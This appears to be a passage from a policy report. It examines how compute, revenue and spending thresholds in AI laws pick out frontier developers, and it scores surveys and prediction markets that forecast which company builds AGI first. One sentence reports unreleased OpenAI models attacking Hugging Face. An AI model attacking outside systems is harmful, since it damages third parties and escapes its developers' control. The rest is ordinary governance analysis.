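*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting the teacher model's compute as well, since narrow counting rules let developers keep much of their work from oversight. A firm could train a teacher with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, keep it private and sell only a student trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The student would fall below the EU threshold, but California would still cover the firm because training the teacher is enough. The EU's exemption is easier to defend when the teacher belongs to a competitor, because the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took.

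The distillation clause that New York dropped would have helped less than it seems. DeepSeek's V3 cost $5.6 million to train, just above the clause's $5 million threshold. But the clause applied only to models distilled from one that had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of compute, so a model distilled from GPT-4 would not have counted.

None of the three laws counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, which does better on many tasks the longer it computes before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Each would fall below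 the threshold, and the law would treat the group as no more dangerous than a single model.

### The case for a first filter

Compute has a practical advantage over any capability test because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, passes the EU line in just under three days and California's in about 29, and the company knows this when it books the chips. The EU makes use of this by requiring developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line, and it accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

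Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite Heim and Koessler's argument that compute works as an initial filter, which identifies models for closer inspection but does not show that they are dangerous. Compute tends to rise with capability and is easier to measure than the quality of a company's data or ideas. The Commission similarly defends a lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which helps it decide whether a model is general-purpose. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission as calling compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable test for now.

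Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that regulating developers based on direct tests for dangerous abilities, though it sounds better than using compute, would give them a reason not to look, because they would come under regulation only if they found something dangerous. Developers can't avoid a compute threshold by not testing, although they can train just below it.

The filter argument is persuasive for models like GPT-4, where a false alarm leads to some paperwork and testing. It is much weaker for K2.5, since nobody inspects a model that the filter lets through. The EU can correct a missed model by designating it, but somebody first has to notice how capable it is, and an open-weight model may already be on thousands of computers by then.

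### How many models will cross the lines

Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

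| By the end of | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

As of April 2025, about 30 public models had passed the lower line and two had passed the higher one. The forecasting method's ranges contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but the method was fitted to data from those same years, so this is only weak evidence that it can predict later counts. The forecast also includes models that nobody will offer in Europe or the United States, and leaves out companies that modify someone else's model enough to take on legal duties for it.

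A regulator with 165 models to check will have little time for each. Many of the models will probably be successive versions from the same few companies, so the number of developers to watch should grow more slowly than the number of models. Even so, a list that long does little to show which developer matters most.

Kumar and Manning's alternative is a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. If it applied to every new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That median is manageable and hardly changes from year to year.

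A moving line would exclude outdated models, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones. If Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP were the record, the line would be at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It would cover GPT-5 and drop GPT-4, which is an improvement. But K2.5, which used more than half the compute needed to reach the EU's present line, would fall short of the new one by a factor of almost nine. The line would also depend on the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. One company could release its smaller competitors from regulation by training a much larger model.

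### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that make the most advanced models instead of sorting the models themselves. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expected frontier development in the United States to involve only five to ten firms. Ball co-wrote their paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

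They compare AI developers to banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, since a drug seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so much of the regulation applies to the whole firm. AI developers are similar because they keep changing their models, their safeguards and the systems around them.

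Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop risky releases. It might also combine a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a lot about them. A rule that applies to each model separately would not cover the combination.

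If an efficient company can match last year's frontier for less than $1 billion, the $1 billion line will miss it, just as the compute line missed K2.5. DeepSeek may be an example, though its yearly spending is hard to establish. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that regulators will face a more diffuse field as progress comes from methods other than pretraining, which would make a short list of big spenders less useful.

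Spending is also open to argument. Google would have to decide which of its engineers' work counts as advanced AI research, and the sample law partly depends on whether a project has the "foreseeable aim" of matching human thinking. Lawyers could spend as long on these questions as engineers would spend counting operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan fairly reply that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, so a legislature wouldn't need to revise the threshold as often. They also see it as a benefit that a high threshold spares start-ups.

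A law can combine the two approaches by using one model's compute to bring the whole company under its rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested this in July 2025, and a law California enacted that September comes close. It requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models. In 2026 several people proposed moving further towards regulation by company. According to Lawfare, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an industry-funded body like FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a similar AI regulator. The federal scheme under which developers share models with government evaluators is currently voluntary (Koonin, 2026).

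### A rich laboratory with nothing to sell

The tests' results differ most for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars and has no product. Suppose such a company is training a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, has no revenue and doesn't plan to release anything until it reaches superintelligence.

| Test | What the laboratory would have to do |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Apparently nothing until it prepares to put a model on the market |
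| California, and New York from January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents, but without the large developers' duties or fines |
| New York's original bill | Meet the full duties once it had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Meet the full duties once it spent, or planned to spend, over $1 billion in a year |

The gap in European law comes from its definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Open Future, 2025). The Commission expects developers to notify it when they are training a large model to sell, but a laboratory with no plans to sell does not have to.

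California's law does better, since the laboratory becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the training run. The law bars it from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and those employees can sue if it does. But because the laboratory has no revenue, it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state any assessment of its internal models, and it can't be fined for failing to report an incident.

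A revenue test would also have identified the two companies that now lead the field late, because new entrants spend heavily for years before they earn much. OpenAI expected to earn less than $50 million, a tenth of the $500 million threshold, in the calendar year before it released GPT-4. Anthropic also earned less than $50 million in the year before it released Claude 3 Opus.

Legislators chose revenue because it protects small firms from paperwork, and because a laboratory without customers has none who could misuse its models. Those models can still do harm, as OpenAI's unreleased models did when they attacked Hugging Face. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify them. A spending test like the one New York dropped would cover a rich laboratory with no revenue, though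 the state would need to see its accounts.

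## Surveys and prediction markets that named a developer

Some forecasters have tried to answer the question more directly than lawmakers have, either by listing everyone who is trying to build AGI or by asking a crowd which company will build it first. AGI isn't the same as a dangerous capability, since a model may learn to break into networks long before anyone agrees to call it AGI. But these lists and percentages name specific developers, so people can check them.

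### Counting AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, published the first list. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 active projects, most of them at universities or companies. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 across 37 countries.

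For both surveys, GCRI's researchers went through the AGI field's journal and conference papers, read earlier technical reviews and searched the web. In 2020 they also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers. A project counted as active if it had published anything, even a blog post, in the previous three years.

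Most of the increase came from a more thorough search. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 24 already existed in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues added the missed projects to the 2017 total, raising it from 45 to at least 70. The number had therefore hardly grown, and they concluded that the field had changed little in three years.

Thirty of the 72 projects were small, with about five full-time staff or fewer, and some looked like one person's hobby. Four were large, with roughly 50 staff or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based brain simulation projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

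The survey found little change even though the researchers collected most of their data between June and September 2020, just after OpenAI had announced GPT-3. They recorded where each project was based, what kind of institution ran it, how big it was, what goals it stated, and whether it shared its code, worked with the military or paid attention to safety. A breakthrough in what a model could do would not have changed any of those entries. The survey's page on OpenAI mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment and changes the institution type from "nonprofit" to "nonprofit, private corporation", but it doesn't mention GPT-3.

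Fitzgerald and colleagues thought a project's ability to build AGI mattered more than its size, but they couldn't judge ability from public statements, and experts disagreed about which technical approach would work. They used size as a rough substitute and warned that it could mislead.

### The 2020 list and the developers of 2026

The table compares the 2020 survey with nine prominent developers of 2026.

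| Developer | Founded | Place in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Listed, large |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Listed, large |
| Meta | 2004, as Facebook | Listed for one medium-sized project, CommAI |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Considered and rejected |
| Z.ai | 2019, as Zhipu AI | Absent |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Not yet founded |
| xAI | 2023 | Not yet founded |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Not yet founded |
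| DeepSeek | 2023 | Not yet founded |

The survey therefore listed three of the nine and missed two. The other four didn't exist in 2020, so no survey that year could have included them.

Meta is a doubtful hit for the survey. CommAI, a Facebook research project to develop general-purpose agents that would help people in daily life, had no obvious connection with the Llama language models that later made Meta important. A stricter judge would give the survey two hits and three misses.

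Alibaba is a clearer miss, because the researchers examined its work. They found five laboratories working on speech, vision, language, city management and decision-making, and classed all their work as narrow AI. They rejected Google Brain for a similar reason, although its researchers had helped to invent the transformer. Z.ai isn't even among the rejected projects, though the survey mentions a brain-inspired computer chip from Tsinghua University, where Z.ai had started the year before.

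These decisions follow from a rule that Fitzgerald and colleagues used to exclude projects that did only deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless the projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many other deep learning projects to examine one by one, and they would have made up most of the list. The survey therefore included OpenAI and DeepMind, which had said they were trying to build AGI, but not groups that were developing the same technology without making that claim. Fitzgerald and colleagues did warn that the field would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning.

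The survey listed all the American and British developers in the table that existed in 2020, at least by the generous count, but neither of the Chinese ones, Z.ai and Alibaba. It did include five other projects led from China, among them laboratories at Baidu and Tencent. The researchers searched mainly in English, which may explain why they missed Z.ai but not why they rejected Alibaba. In 2017 Baum had suggested that policymaking could be simpler because almost all the projects were in the United States or allied countries, but four of the nine developers in the table are Chinese.

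A project's size was a better guide to whether it would become a leading developer than its presence on the list. Two of the four largest projects became leading developers, compared with at most one of the other 68. The other two large projects were brain simulations that have since ended, the Human Brain Project in 2023 and Blue Brain in 2024. A regulator who could watch only four projects in 2020 would have done well to pick the largest, even though half the effort would have been wasted.

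That regulator would also have been watching Anthropic's founders without knowing it, because they were still at OpenAI while GCRI collected its data. Several of xAI's founders later came from listed projects too, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had done research with Google Brain. DeepSeek was the exception, since it grew out of a hedge fund. A list of organisations can show where future founders are likely to be working, but not which employees are about to leave.

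A later list used training compute instead of stated ambitions. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* repeats it from another forecasting site. The list, from April 2023, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as frontier laboratories and said that Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join them if their training compute grew about tenfold. Four of those eight are among the nine developers in the table, a much better rate than the survey's three in 72, though the list's makers had nearly three more years of evidence. Like the survey, the list named no Chinese company. It also omitted xAI, which Musk had incorporated the month before.

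### Who will develop the first AGI?

Volunteers on the website Metaculus forecast future events using percentages instead of lists. The answer to one question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, was "no". *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a harder question, is still open.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
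| Alphabet (Google) | 34.6% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 17.7% | 26.4% |
| Everyone else | 26.0% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Forecasters | 61 | 61 | 78 |

Anthropic gained about eight points between August 2025 and mid-2026 and overtook OpenAI. Nearly all of the gain came from "everyone else", which lost seven points, while Alphabet lost one and a half. The forecasters had become more confident that the winner would be one of three companies. In mid-2026 they gave 10.5% to "other", which covers every developer the question doesn't name, including any not yet founded.

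The timing of the shift fits Anthropic's progress, but there were too few forecasters to tell what caused it. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so 17 newcomers who favoured Anthropic could have moved the figures noticeably even if few of the original 61 forecasters had changed their forecasts. The number of forecasters later rose to 98, compared with about 1,900 on the site's main question about when AGI will arrive.

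The forecasters may also be predicting different events. Metaculus has one question about a "weakly general" AI system, with a median forecast of September 2027, and another about a "general" one, with a median of November 2030. The definition of AGI could also affect which company gets there first. If AGI has to control a robot as well as write and reason, a company with a strong robotics group has a better chance than one that sells only software.

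In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in surveys of AI researchers. The median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but didn't expect full automation of work until 2116. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

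Metaculus plans to close the question about the first AGI in January 2076 at the latest, but could settle it in about four years if the forecasts of AGI's arrival are right. Because there can be only one first AGI, the question will give only one result. Many results are needed to check whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts it would need to check this.

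Small changes in wording can also change which company is the favourite. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a play-money market, gave OpenAI and Microsoft 29%, Google 24% and Anthropic 12%. The Information found two other Manifold markets with Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first. A company can develop AGI without revealing it, and if nobody has AGI by 2030, the first market may resolve to whoever has made the most progress. The forecasts also come from different dates, which may account for some of the difference.

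Manifold also has a market on incumbents and entrants, *In 2028, will traditional Big Tech be clearly ahead of AI-specific companies*, which put the chance at 31%. That low figure doesn't necessarily favor the newer firms, because the market's rules count anything Google develops inside DeepMind as the work of an AI-specific company. Gemini comes from Google DeepMind, so Google could have the best model and the answer could still be "no". The question's creator may also cancel it if the distinction has blurred by 2028, and it arguably already has.

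### Forecasts with a date and a score

We can learn more about the forecasters from questions that close within a year. Betting sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people trade on which company will have the top-ranked model on a given date. A contract pays $1 if the named company wins, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site with no money at stake, posts similar questions and publishes its crowd's final forecasts beside the results.

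The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. For a question with *k* possible answers,

$$B = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability given to answer *i*, and *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that answer turns out to be right and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Unlike the logarithmic score, it never gives an infinite penalty, so even Musk's "0%" would have cost at most 2.

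Forecasters get the best (lowest) score on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone correctly thinks a company has a 70% chance of winning. Reporting 70% gives an average score of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for reporting 100% and 0.50 for reporting 50%.

Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) asked which developer would lead Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2025. OpenAI was ahead when the question opened in December 2024, but Google won.

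| Answer | Final forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 93% | 1 | 0.0049 |
| OpenAI | 3% | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Anthropic | 3% | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Meta | 1% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| xAI | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Another organisation | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.0068** |

The crowd's score of 0.0068 is far better than the 0.83 that equal chances for all six answers would have scored, but it covers only the last forecast before the question closed. Google had been first in the ranking four days earlier, so the crowd only had to predict that nothing would change. A forecaster who in December 2024 had given OpenAI 50%, Google 30%, Anthropic 10%, and Meta and xAI 5% each would have scored about 0.76 for that forecast, only a little better than the equal split. Good Judgment Open grades its members on their average score across all the days they have a forecast in place, so people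 who see a change coming do better.

The same crowd did much worse on Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, a competition in solving visual puzzles. It gave OpenAI 29%, "another organization" 28%, Google 17%, Anthropic and xAI 9% each, DeepSeek 6% and Meta 3%. None of the six named companies won. The Brier score was

$$(0.28-1)^2 + 0.29^2 + 0.17^2 + 2(0.09^2) + 0.06^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.65$$

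while an equal split among the seven answers would have scored 0.86. The crowd was still right to take the unnamed competitors seriously. A forecaster who had considered only the six companies and ignored "another organization" would have scored more than 1.

Two results are far too few to establish a track record, and the outcome of one was nearly certain by the end. Longer forecasts are also unstable. The next Arena question, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), had ten months left before closing in January 2026. Google was then the favourite with 41%, but it had lost 12 points in a month, while OpenAI had gained 11.

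In that forecast xAI had 14% and Anthropic 13%. Three months later Anthropic announced the first model to finish one of AISI's simulated network attacks. The crowd may not have been wrong, because the Arena only ranks public models by popularity. But anyone who used that ranking to look for dangerous capabilities would have started with the wrong companies.

Questions about particular abilities come closer to what a regulator needs to know. When Epoch AI checked forecasts of AI progress in 2025, it found that the median forecaster had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, to rise from 72% to 88%, but it reached only 81%. The forecasters made a larger error on Cybench, a test of hacking, where they underestimated progress. One argument for caution had been that developers might not publish high hacking scores because these would bring more scrutiny. That concern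 was reasonable, and it applies to every forecast that depends on what developers choose to report.

### A forecast for developers that don't exist yet

None of these methods can identify a company that does not exist yet, but a forecaster can estimate how much probability to set aside for such companies by picking a past date and counting how many of the nine developers in the table had not yet been founded. This uses the nine as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens.

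| Years before December 2026 | Developers not yet founded |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 9 |
| 4 | 3 of 9 |
| 6 | 4 of 9 |
| 8 | 5 of 9 |
| 12 | 6 of 9 |

If the next four years resemble the last four, about a third of the leading developers at the end of 2030 will be companies that don't exist today. That date is close to Metaculus's median for AGI's arrival. Which developer will be the source of serious harm therefore depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, a company founded next year will have almost no time to catch up. If it takes until 2036, the past suggests that more than half of the leaders could be new.

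The one-third figure needs adjusting because conditions have changed and because joining the leaders is easier than beating them. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, are convenient for this. Three out of nine is odds of 3 to 6.

The cost of computing power is a reason to lower the figure. A company starting today would need far more money than xAI did to match the leaders' spending, though DeepSeek and Moonshot have stayed fairly close with much less compute. Cutting the odds to a third seems reasonable.

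One reason for a higher estimate is that many more people now have the kind of experience that Anthropic's and xAI's founders had, and investors are willing to fund them. This might raise the odds by half.

The last adjustment accounts for new companies lagging behind the leaders. Of the three developers founded in 2023, only xAI has led a major public ranking, and not for long. Moonshot has come close. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that in October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On the latest version of that index, however, it is 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. The odds that a new company has the single most capable model should fall to about a third again.

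| Step | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of leaders founded in the past four years | 3 to 6 | 33% |
| Computing costs more (odds × 1/3) | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| More people have the experience (odds × 1.5) | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Followers lag behind (odds × 1/3) | 1 to 12 | 8% |

On these assumptions, about 20% of the leading developers at the end of 2030, or roughly two out of nine, will be companies founded after today. The chance that one of these new companies has the best model is about 8%. The lag adjustment doesn't apply when forecasting which developer will first publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as Astra, because a follower could easily do that. For that forecast, 20% is a better starting point than 8%, though Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are the obvious favourites.

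Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) can serve as a rough check. It counts laboratories that reach the leading group within two years of their founding. In May 2024, its 24 forecasters gave a 49% chance of none or one and a 36% chance of two or three. By mid-2026 it had 41 forecasters, and the figures were almost the same, at 50% and 33%. The forecast's average is also about two.

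The agreement is partly luck, since the questions differ. On Metaculus, a laboratory counts as leading only if it has done a training run with at least 1% of the compute of the largest run so far. If Grok 4's run were the record, Kimi K2.5 would just pass, with about 1.2% of that compute. But Moonshot would have missed the two-year limit, because it was almost three years old when it released the model.

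It is also hard to define a new laboratory. Traders commenting on Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* pointed out that if the best model had open weights, dozens or even hundreds of groups could release slightly modified versions that performed just as well. One of those groups might then count as a new leader without having trained a frontier model. The forecast above avoids this problem by counting only organisations that train their own models.

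A forecast of 8% for companies that don't exist yet is hard to reconcile with the 10.5% that Metaculus forecasters gave to "other". It would leave only 2.5% for every existing company the question doesn't name, which may include Safe Superintelligence, and for any government that builds AGI by itself. Forecasters on the same site give an 11% chance that a government project develops the first AGI. These figures are consistent only if most such projects would involve a company the question already names. Either 8% is too high or the forecasters are paying too little attention to outsiders, and nine cases are too few to tell which.

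Nine cases are very weak evidence. If they were independent, three out of nine would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 70% for the true share. Applying the same adjustments to those two figures gives a final forecast between 1% and 28%. That range doesn't account for error in the adjustments, which are guesses.

The cases aren't independent, either. xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek all began in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's success, so they are closer to one event than three. That is why the count rises from zero to three when the period grows from three years to four. Someone who had chosen three years would have started from 0% and made the same mistake as Musk. The nine companies were also chosen with hindsight. Replacing Alibaba with a fourth company from 2023 would raise the starting figure from 33% to 44%.

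The 8% forecast can at least be scored at the end of 2030. If the best model then belongs to a company that already exists, the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.01, and a forecast of 20% would get 0.08. If it belongs to a new company, the scores would be 1.69 and 1.28. Lower scores are better, but a single outcome would not show which forecast was the better estimate in 2026.
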